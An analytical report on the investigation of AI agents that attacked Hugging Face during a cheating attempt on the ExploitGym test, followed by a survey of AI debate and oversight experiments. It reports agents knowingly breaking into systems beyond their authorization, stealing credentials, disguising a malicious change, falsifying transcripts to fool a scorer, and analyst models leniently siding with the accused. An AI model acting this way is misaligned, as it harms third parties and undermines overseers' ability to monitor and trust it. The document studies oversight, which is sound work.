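In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI later let outside researchers examine the records. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They used roughly $400,000 worth of AI analysis to review this material.

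The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, which they used mostly to look for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the secret strings, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for using the wrong method. Many joined the attack hoping to learn how this scorer worked, though OpenAI was not checking transcripts.

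### What the records established

Hugging Face's own records, as well as OpenAI's, show that the attack happened. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The two sets of records also agree about the end of the attack. Hugging Face reports that it cut off access on 13 July, and the agents' transcripts from around then show them discovering that their stolen credentials no longer worked.

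The investigators took longer to establish which agents had done what. At first, they were not sure that a name on the message board always belonged to the same agent. By the third visit, they had enough transcripts to trace nearly any message to its writer. Knowing who wrote each message matters for wrongly upheld accusations because, by the investigators' count, about 500 of the agents that used the board did not join the attack. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it.

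The records were also unusually good evidence that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Searches of 10 to 30 transcripts found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task.

The agents' reasons for attacking are less certain. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that they wanted to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most mainly wanted information about the scorer. An AI analyst had tagged the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these tags carefully, and thought the two motives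 were often hard to tell apart. The transcripts are therefore strong evidence of what the agents knew, but much weaker evidence of their main motive.

### Missing and altered records

For most of the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI later found the writers of six of the 15 in the same transcripts, and a larger sample suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

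On the third visit, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, many of them new, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. When the investigators repeated the test with 100 random messages, an AI analyst found the exact action behind 93 and the probable writer of six more. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they now had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and that these transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity itself. The rest was lost when an agent's computer was reset or its transcript ended early.

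These are good estimates, but one untraced message in 100 is consistent with about 5% of the activity coming from agents whose transcripts were missing. The test also counts only activity that left a message on this board, and agents sometimes communicated elsewhere, though probably not much. The engineering manager could use the same test in the login dispute by picking 100 changed lines of code at random and looking in the agent's log for the command that wrote each one. If ten of the commands are missing, she knows the log is incomplete before anybody argues about what it contains.

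The extra transcripts filled gaps and also changed the team's account of what happened. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the team learned only on the third visit that one agent had coordinated much of the cheating and that agents had tampered with the transcripts. The team reached a decent understanding of many of these discoveries only on the last day. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, its account would have left out events that the team now considers central.

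About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded commands or results did not match what had happened. All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious. The automated search had missed some cases, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler ones. They thought extensive undetected tampering was unlikely because they would have expected to see moderately sophisticated attempts too, and they found none.

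The agents tampered because they expected the transcript to determine whether they passed. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned only about tricking the automated scorer, never about tricking people. An accused agent that expects a hearing based on its log has a similar incentive to tamper, so a log that is reliable in routine use may become less reliable once agents learn that it can be used to convict them. Much of the evidence of what the agents knew survived because they showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, but a later model might disguise its own.

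### Analysts that took the agents' side

The transcripts were too long for three people to read. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares their combined length to 10,000 typical novels. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. These copies wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and often managed further copies.

Some of the analysts' mistakes were ordinary. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did not catch these errors for some time and expect others remain. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them.

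The analysts also often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, which is a more serious problem for accusations. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and described the change as temporary network diagnostics. The analyst's report did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it said the first may have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the project's owner might have approved it too. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers approved the job.

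Sol was also one of the accused, making up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Nearly all the others were copies of an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues saw no analyst lie, but they could not rule out deception and doubted they would have detected it. They worried that reading about agents helping one another might make an analyst more likely to do the same. *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph* (Sloan, 2026) describes the simplest version of this risk, in which a model reads transcripts from related models and reports nothing wrong.

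Nobody compared Sol with analysts from another company, so the case doesn't show that Sol was lenient because the models were from the same family. Sol's leniency also differs from the leniency towards a model's own work that Khullar and colleagues measured, because Sol had not written most of these transcripts. A long transcript gives the agent's reasons for each act, and a reader may absorb those reasons even if a different model wrote them. If so, the login company would not solve the problem by using a fresh copy as its watchdog, and even a different model might not solve it.

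The leniency makes some of the investigation's findings less reliable than others. When an analyst reports that an agent knew it was out of bounds and quotes the line, a person can check the quote. But the investigators also report that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They base this on searches by Sol that found little, and a lenient reader would find little whether or not the agents were deceptive. The finding that no agent tried to alert a human has the same weakness, although an attempted warning is harder to overlook than a motive is to misread.

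### Who controlled the evidence

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It drew partly on the outside investigation, so agreement between the two reports is not fully independent confirmation. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and their terms did not cover checking its claims or judging OpenAI's planned remedies. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, OpenAI announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring.

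OpenAI also set the dates that the investigators could cover and could remove any non-public information from their report. It limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and the other excerpts are paraphrased. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

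Readers of the report objected to these terms. Some thought the team was far too small, and that an investigation is not independent if the company can edit the result and refuse the next visit. Others pointed to events outside the dates covered. OpenAI has said that its agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May, and that they kept breaking into the company's systems after 13 July. One reader defended OpenAI, noting that it had invited the investigators back twice when the first data proved inadequate.

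The objection about dates seems to me the most damaging for a judgment about purpose, because it matters whether the agent joined an existing habit of cheating or invented it under pressure from an impossible task. Evidence from the earlier months could help show which happened, but some of it is gone. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system that hosted the earlier messages, which it says erased them. For the preceding ten days, the investigators had one transcript and OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

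METR had asked for more than this before the investigation began. According to The Decoder's summary of its proposals, AI companies should log every such incident and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The researchers should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR also wants to remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. All this could take weeks or months.

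In the Hugging Face case, the investigators interviewed nine researchers and eventually received nearly complete transcripts. But OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so they could not rerun it with altered information, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. How training had produced the behaviour was outside the investigation's scope.

### What a debate might have changed

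Nobody ran a debate, and no accused agent answered the charges, so the effect of a debate can only be inferred. An opponent would probably have helped in the case of the disguised change to the Hugging Face project. The second analyst was a reviewer and was not assigned to attack the excuse. Suppose one copy of Sol had to argue that the act was deceptive and another had to defend it. The defender says that the agent had approval, and its opponent asks who gave it. If the defender names the message board, the opponent can point out that the board's members were attackers too and had no authority over the project. If the defender says that the agent may have thought the owner approved, the opponent can ask for the line in the transcript where the agent says so. A person could check either answer in minutes, without reading the rest of the transcript.

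This depends on the opponent noticing the weakness. Both analysts accepted the board's approval as an excuse, and a third copy might too. Wijk and colleagues got somewhat better results by changing the analysts' instructions, which suggests that an explicit instruction to attack the excuse would help, though not if the copies were colluding.

Debate would have helped much less with the missing transcripts. During the second visit, both debaters would have had transcripts of only roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and neither could have cited the missing ones to dispute an account. They might have agreed on an account that the third visit overturned. Both might also have overlooked the falsified tool calls.

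The main model could not have taken part in any case, because even OpenAI's researchers no longer had access to it. Another model could have argued on its behalf using the transcripts, but could not have shown how the agents would have answered questions. A company that wants to hear from an accused agent has to store the model securely and let investigators question it.

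## Whether the accused's rebuttal helps the judge

Storing an accused model so that investigators can question it is worthwhile only if its answers improve the verdict. Judges may do better after a debate purely because of the accuser's criticism. In the login dispute, the watchdog's report already points the manager to a file and a line. The agent's reply might correct a mistake in that report, but it might also persuade her to dismiss a true accusation.

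In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal measured the criticism and the reply separately. One model, the proposer, answered a problem. Another copy of it, the critic, read the answer and said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The proposer is in the position of the accused, and the critic is in the position of a watchdog that may also report that nothing is wrong. The judge read one of four things:

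- the answer alone
- the answer and the proposer's defence of it (consultancy)
- the answer and the critic's opening statement
- the full debate, in which both sides made further speeches

The consultant here is the accused, so in consultancy the judge hears only the defence. Debate's gain over consultancy therefore measures how much the accusation helps the judge. Whether the rebuttal helps a judge who has already heard the accusation can be tested by comparing the full debate with the critic's opening alone.

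### What the criticism adds

The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. An answer counted as right if it passed hidden tests or matched a hidden solution grid. The judge saw the problem and the answer, so neither debater had private evidence.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalizes a judge for always giving the same verdict. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for each possible verdict. Each score is 2*c*/(2*c* + *a* + *m*), where *c* is how often the judge gave that verdict correctly, *a* is how often she gave it wrongly and *m* is how often she should have given it but did not. A judge who upholds all of 100 accusations, 90 of them true, scores 0.95 for upholding and 0 for dismissing, so her macro-F1 is 0.47.

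The last two columns of this table give shares of all verdicts, first after consultancy and then after debate:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong answers endorsed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% |
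| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

The gains on the last two pairings are too small to distinguish from zero. The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, and they consider this figure more reliable.

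Endorsing a wrong answer corresponds to dismissing a true accusation. Debate reduced this error by 7.3 to 10.0 points on the three pairings where it helped, and hardly changed the opposite error, which corresponds to upholding a false accusation. Judges still endorsed many wrong answers after debate. About 26% of the large Qwen model's programs were wrong, and its judge endorsed roughly 61% of those after consultancy and 33% after debate.

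Some of these endorsements don't dismiss an accusation, because the critic never made one. The Opus critic agreed with about half of the wrong grids that its own copy had produced, and the Gemini critic agreed with about a fifth. The judge could trust the Gemini critic's objections more than those of the smaller Qwen critic, since about 3% of the Gemini critic's objections were false, compared with a third of the Qwen critic's.

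### When a judge can use the criticism

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could from the answer alone. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was either slightly worse at this than the judge or less than a point better. A stronger judge also gained less from debate. When the researchers gave the large Qwen debates to a judge as strong as the debaters, macro-F1 from the answer alone rose from 0.66 to 0.80, but macro-F1 after a full debate stayed at about 0.84. Debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Similarly, a manager who knew the login system well would gain less from the watchdog.

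The judge also had to check the criticism instead of trusting it. One contest problem asked for a tree, a branching network of points, whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than the number of points, *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. When the judge saw only the answer, it tried the problem's examples and one trivial case, and accepted the program. After the critic explained the true minimum, the judge tried a tree of three points with a total of 3, saw that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program. In the login dispute, a watchdog would prompt the same kind of check by telling the manager to try a passcode that expires during a password reset.

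Claude Opus reviewed samples of the judges' reasoning for signs of such checking. On the three successful pairings, judges with a critic did their own checking in 91–100% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, also checked less when it had a critic's opinion to repeat. Nobody compared Claude Opus's labels with a human's, but labelling errors alone probably don't explain differences this large. Both conditions also failed on the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show how much each one matters.

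The criticism is useless if the dispute has no reliable answer. In earlier experiments, which they described in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. On one programming benchmark, judges endorsed 90% of wrong answers after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and an audit flagged problems in 57% of the benchmark's tasks. One task described a range of dates as including both ends, which makes ten days from 1 to 10 January, but its test accepted only nine. An agent can face the same problem if the company accuses it of breaking a rule that has two reasonable readings, and better arguments cannot fix the rule.

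### What the reply adds

Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference to the judges' scores. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without these speeches on 94% to 99% of problems. For the large Qwen models, the full debate used about twice as many tokens (the units of text that companies charge for) as the version that ended with the critic's opening.

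The speeches did change the verdicts of the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B. Over 988 problems, it switched from rejecting the answer to endorsing it 104 times, and the other way 28 times. Its total error rate barely changed, because wrongly rejected answers fell from 11.4% of verdicts to 7.5% while wrongly endorsed ones rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. The exchange cleared about as many guilty agents as innocent ones. The judge seems to have become more likely to side with the proposer, but no better at telling who was right.

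This result may not be due entirely to the accused, because the researchers removed both the critic's and the proposer's later speeches. They had also warned the judge that evaluated code that the proposer's defence might be biased, which could have made a good reply look useless. But when they dropped this warning for the large Qwen models, the judge scored 0.847 both with and without the later speeches.

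Judges also made mistakes that a reply could make worse. On the puzzles, at least 89% of wrong endorsements came from judges who adopted the proposer's framing. In one case, the proposer described its grid as four quarters, each a copy or mirror image of the original. The judge confirmed that the grid fitted this description and accepted the grid, although 165 cells were wrong. It could have learned from one of the puzzle's examples that the description was false. The login agent invites the same mistake when it describes its change as moving the expiry test. The manager might find a test in the new file and stop there, without checking whether expired passcodes still fail.

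On the programming tasks, critics often invented step-by-step traces of what the code would do. One critic traced a correct program, left out a step that reduced a counter, and reported the wrong output. The proposer pointed out the missing step, and the critic repeated the same trace. The proposer's reply was sound, but a judge who only reads the exchange has two conflicting accounts of the code and must work out which is right.

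Judges also invented evidence. In another case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge falsely claimed that the program had a special rule for zero and endorsed the program with 99% confidence. Running the code would have exposed both inventions within seconds. A test account is therefore likely to help the engineering manager more than another round of argument about the effect.

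### What a reply could add in a real accusation

These results give the manager little reason to wait for the agent's reply if the watchdog has already named a test she can run. They are much weaker evidence about disputes in which the accused knows something nobody else does, because the critic and the judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiment could see everything they needed to decide whether the answer was correct.

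Suppose a support manager asked the coding agent, in a private message, to accept passcodes for 30 seconds after they expire, because customers with slow phones were getting locked out. The watchdog has read the code and the agent's log but not this message, and it reports sabotage. The agent can refute the charge by citing the message, and a program can confirm that the manager sent it. If 20 of every 100 accusations are false, and 12 of those arise because the watchdog lacks a document like this one, replies could clear 12 innocent agents without helping a guilty one, as long as guilty agents cannot forge messages.

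The reply is much less useful if the agent only says that it was tidying up, since a guilty agent would say the same. The manager is then in much the same position as Qwen3-4B, and the reply may just make her more lenient. She should let the agent answer, but change her mind about the agent's purpose only if the answer gives her something to check.

The accused can tie its reply to particular charges and evidence. *DIAGPaper* (2026) describes a system for finding weaknesses in scientific papers, in which an "author" model answers each criticism separately. The model labels the criticism valid, partly valid or invalid, and rates how strongly the paper under review supports its response. The login agent could answer the charges of act, effect and purpose in the same way. But it should not also decide which charges are valid, because a guilty agent would reject them all.

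Replies may also matter more when the critic is dishonest. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about this line of research, objected that the procedure was a grader with extra help rather than adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. Their critics could agree with the proposer, and the critics' instructions described the exchange as a collaborative review. An accuser that gains from every accusation might make some up, and the accused might then be the only party with a reason to expose them.

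*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides some evidence for this from training. Its critics competed against the model whose mathematics they criticized. With the standard judge, letting the model reply to the criticism did not help. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. Against this judge, critics learned to bluff, often by inventing quotations or claiming that the model had misread the question. Adding a reply made the weakened judge more reliable, and the trained model became nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and no reply. Although the model learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic in its replies, the judge went back to examining the mathematics.

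This result is compatible with the one from Elasky and colleagues. A reply may have little to correct when an honest critic makes errors, but it has a great deal to correct when the critic has learned to invent evidence. But the training result reflects the combined effect of many debates on a model, so it does not show how much one reply improves one verdict.

### An attacker and an appointed defender

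*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) used debate to decide whether a language model's response to a user is unsafe, a question closer to an accusation. An attacker argues that the response breaks the rules or could lead to real harm, and a defender argues that it complies, falls under an exemption or would be hard to misuse. Both must base their arguments on passages that a search tool retrieves from written safety policies. After two rounds, a judge rates the regulatory and practical threats from 1 to 3 each. A total of 5 or 6 means unsafe, 4 is borderline, and anything lower is safe.

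Suleymanov and colleagues compared this with single judges built on the same models. The table shows average accuracy across their benchmarks, and accuracy on a separate set of responses that three people had labelled:

| Method | Model | Benchmarks | Human-labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge, basic prompt | GPT-OSS-20B | 83% | 73.4% |
| Single judge, reasoning prompt | GPT-OSS-20B | 85% | 78.8% |
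| CourtGuard, two rounds | GPT-OSS-20B | 87% | 91.4% |
| Single judge, basic prompt | Llama-3-70B | 63% | 50.5% |
| Single judge, reasoning prompt | Llama-3-70B | 86% | 76.9% |
| CourtGuard, two rounds | Llama-3-70B | 86% | 91.6% |

On the human-labelled set, CourtGuard with GPT-OSS-20B caught 95.7% of the unsafe responses and cleared 88.5% of the safe ones, compared with 78.6% and 79.0% for the single judge with the reasoning prompt. CourtGuard therefore reduced both kinds of error, whereas the critics in the programming and puzzle debates mainly helped judges reject wrong answers.

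But the single judges in the table did not have the written policies, which may explain much of the difference. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model designed to apply a written policy without debate, was right on 91.9% of the human-labelled set. It had an advantage because its instructions follow the same safety standard that the human labellers used. When Suleymanov and colleagues kept the two-round debate and added a second set of policies, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 84.0% to 88.7%. If the accuser and the judge can both read the relevant rule, they may not need much debate about it.

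CourtGuard's main results don't include a version with an attacker but no defender, so they cannot show what the defence contributes. The nearest comparison is between one round and two, because according to the paper's formulas each side responds to what the other said in the previous round. On the human-labelled set, the second round raised accuracy from 89.2% to 91.6% with Llama and lowered it from 91.8% to 91.4% with GPT-OSS. Even a clear gain would not have shown that the accused should speak, because CourtGuard's defender did not necessarily write the disputed response and has no private knowledge of why the model wrote it.

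### No direct test yet

No published experiment appears to have combined a watchdog, an accused AI and a human judge. In *Interrogation Protocols for AI Control* (2026), a weaker, trusted model asks an untrusted agent to justify a single action, then tries to tell whether the answer is honest. The agent answers for its own conduct, but the model that questions it is also the judge, and no human takes part. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the debaters accuse characters in detective stories rather than each other. Results from model judges also may not carry over to people, because *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that the two respond differently to debate.

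A direct test looks feasible. A company could plant faults in some of its agents' work, let a watchdog make accusations, and show the accused's reply to half of the judges. If the reply raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, about 300 verdicts with it and 300 without would usually be enough to detect the difference. At an hour per verdict, that is 600 hours of engineers' time. Detecting a change of the same size separately in the rates of wrongly dismissed and wrongly upheld accusations would take about twice as many verdicts. The cases would have to include innocent agents with context that the watchdog lacks and guilty agents with a reason to lie, because a reply seems most likely to change the verdict in those cases.

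## How accurate non-expert judges are after hearing both sides

Nobody has tested a debate between a watchdog and an accused AI in front of a human judge, so the nearest evidence comes from debate experiments on other questions. In these, researchers assign each debater one of two answers, so one debater always has to defend a false answer. That debater has much less at stake than an agent accused of sabotage, but the experiments still measure how often a person in the engineering manager's position reaches the right verdict.

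### Questions about stories the judge has not read

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, many of them science-fiction stories. Only the debaters read the passage, and the judge relied on what they wrote or quoted. In the later experiments, researchers chose questions that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds to read the text but got right with unlimited time.

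In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave judges one or two rounds of argument written by people, which did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates, in which the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, produced 413 sessions. Judges were right 84% of the time after human debates and 74% after human consultancies. The best possible score was probably about 92.5%, because some questions had no clear answer. The ten-point difference is only just statistically significant, and the researchers added consultancy partway through, so the two groups were not perfectly matched.

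Under the scoring rule with a penalty for extra rounds, a judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Only the human debates led to a better average, −0.89, compared with −1.24 after human consultancies and −1.20 after debates between copies of GPT-4.

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got a dishonest expert to reveal the key evidence. In a debate, an opponent can fix this by quoting the evidence. But in 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had overlooked or misused important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer the opening statements. The manager can avoid stopping too early by always hearing one more reply before she rules.

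In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues then showed that debates between AI models could help too. GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a model chose the most persuasive. The 21 human judges, who had all passed a trial period, gave 953 verdicts in the final test. They were right 60% of the time without help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. For model judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than judges who only read the transcript, so the manager may not need to take part in the exchange.

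Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. When both sides argued better, the side with the correct answer gained more, perhaps because the story contained better quotations to support it. But these models had learned to be fairly honest, and Khan and colleagues were unsure whether the result would hold for deceptive models.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues checked whether the benefit extended beyond reading tests. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets, including ones on mathematics, logic, science and images, and used only models as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine. Compared with having the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only where the debaters had a passage that the judge could not see, and elsewhere it helped a little or not at all. Even on the reading tasks, a judge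 that could read the passage did better than one that heard a debate about it.

Kenton and colleagues also let a model choose which answer to defend, much as a watchdog chooses whom to accuse. When the model argued alone, judges believed it equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, judges were slightly less likely to accept a correct answer and much less likely to accept a wrong one. If accusations work the same way, letting the accused reply would prevent many false accusations from being upheld but cause a few true ones to be dismissed.

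### Why hiding the passage matters

A judge who cannot see the story starts out guessing, so every verified quotation gives her new information. Some of the improvement would therefore occur even if the debaters never answered each other. When the judge already has all the evidence, the debaters can only offer better reasoning, which she has to recognise as better. Elasky and colleagues found that, with code and puzzles, this worked only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

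Disputes about act and effect often resemble the reading tests. The manager has not read the login system's logs, but the watchdog and the agent have, and a program can verify what they quote. Khan and colleagues point out that without such verification, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to find out.

But the logs are much longer than the stories. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges saw about 3.5% of the story, or roughly 1,000 characters. The same share of the coding agent's change would be 2,100 lines, far more than the manager can check in an hour, so the debaters would have to direct her to a much smaller part. Recursive debate is meant to do this, but the judges in these experiments read whole exchanges, so the results don't measure how well people would judge a narrowed dispute.

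The debaters can't quote a passage stating the agent's purpose unless the agent wrote it down. Both sides may agree on every line of the log and still disagree about why the agent moved the expiry test. The manager then has the same facts as the debaters and must decide which explanation fits them better. This is closer to the tasks on which debate gave little or no help. It may be even harder, because researchers generally choose questions with known answers, whereas nobody may ever know for certain what the agent intended.

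### Judges who already have an opinion

The reading experiments used fictional stories so that judges would have no prior opinion. But the manager may well have one, perhaps because the agent has done good work for her before. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied people with strong views about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 whose beliefs matched the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued one or both sides over three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could ask questions.

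Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both the sceptics and the other judges. Consultancy raised the sceptics' accuracy by five points but lowered the other judges' by more than seven, so debate's advantage over consultancy among sceptics was too small to rule out chance.

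The consultancies, in which judges heard only one side, show what can happen when a false accusation goes unanswered. In 140 of them, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, and the judge changed their mind about half the time. Judges with mainstream beliefs went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of all consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates.

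The judges' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy. After debate they scored 0.231, only slightly better than always saying 50%.

Model judges instructed to imitate the human participants were 78.5% accurate after debate, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of judge without a persona. Rahman and colleagues tested climate change claims only with model judges, so their human results cover only COVID-19 claims.

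### The 2026 experiments

Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) tested people on subjects they were unlikely to know well. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies, including quantum computers and artificial organs. In one pair, about US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government banned such flights, and the false one was that it paid for research and then gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The debates did not involve a text hidden from the judges or a tool for verifying quotations.

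*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports 507 human judgments across five experiments. Each person judged only one dispute, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never worked.

In the main debate experiment, accuracy among the 92 participants rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people who heard a single consultant, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than after debate.

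This is good evidence that debate corrected mistakes, but much weaker evidence that people can be relied on to judge such debates. A result of 57.6% from 92 people is compatible with guessing, although the improvement from 41.3% is unlikely to be luck. Judges with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than guessing. The false statements were hard to reject because the researchers had designed them to fit that belief. A manager who is convinced that coding agents never sabotage their work might likewise dismiss a good case against one of them.

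Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to models generally less capable than the debaters. The table shows some of the judges to which they had given no false beliefs:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
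| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Most of these models were far more accurate than the people, but their training data probably included the relevant facts. It would not include what one company's coding agent did last Tuesday, so the models would not have this advantage in the login dispute.

The researchers told half of the model judges to adopt a false general view, so that models would also start from mistaken beliefs. Debate then raised accuracy significantly for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not for Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy among the Claude judges with a false view fell from 13% to 8%. They may just have been following instructions, because their prompt told them to judge from the assigned perspective, though it also told them to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong reasons.

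Khan and colleagues had found that debate helped model judges a great deal. Carro and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the hidden story, because debate may help more when it supplies missing information than when it has to overturn a belief. The results for single human judges fit this explanation:

| Experiment | Material the judge could not see | Before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
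|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | The debaters' reference sources | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | None | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

The experiments also differ in their judges, debaters and questions, so hidden information may not explain the whole pattern. Still, the manager should probably expect results closer to the first two rows when the agent and the watchdog can quote a log, and closer to the last row when they argue about purpose.

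### Panels of judges

The company could ask several engineers to judge the dispute. Carro and colleagues tested this by putting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combining their existing verdicts. The majority vote was correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the best result for people in that study.

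Most of this improvement came from the debate. In the three experiments that supplied the verdicts, individual judges were right 54% to 63% of the time after reading the debate, so voting added only a few points. That is about what one would expect, since if three judges are each right 58% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 62% of the time. It would take about a hundred such judges to reach 95%. In practice even a hundred might not be enough, because they would all read the same debate and one misleading argument could fool many of them at once.

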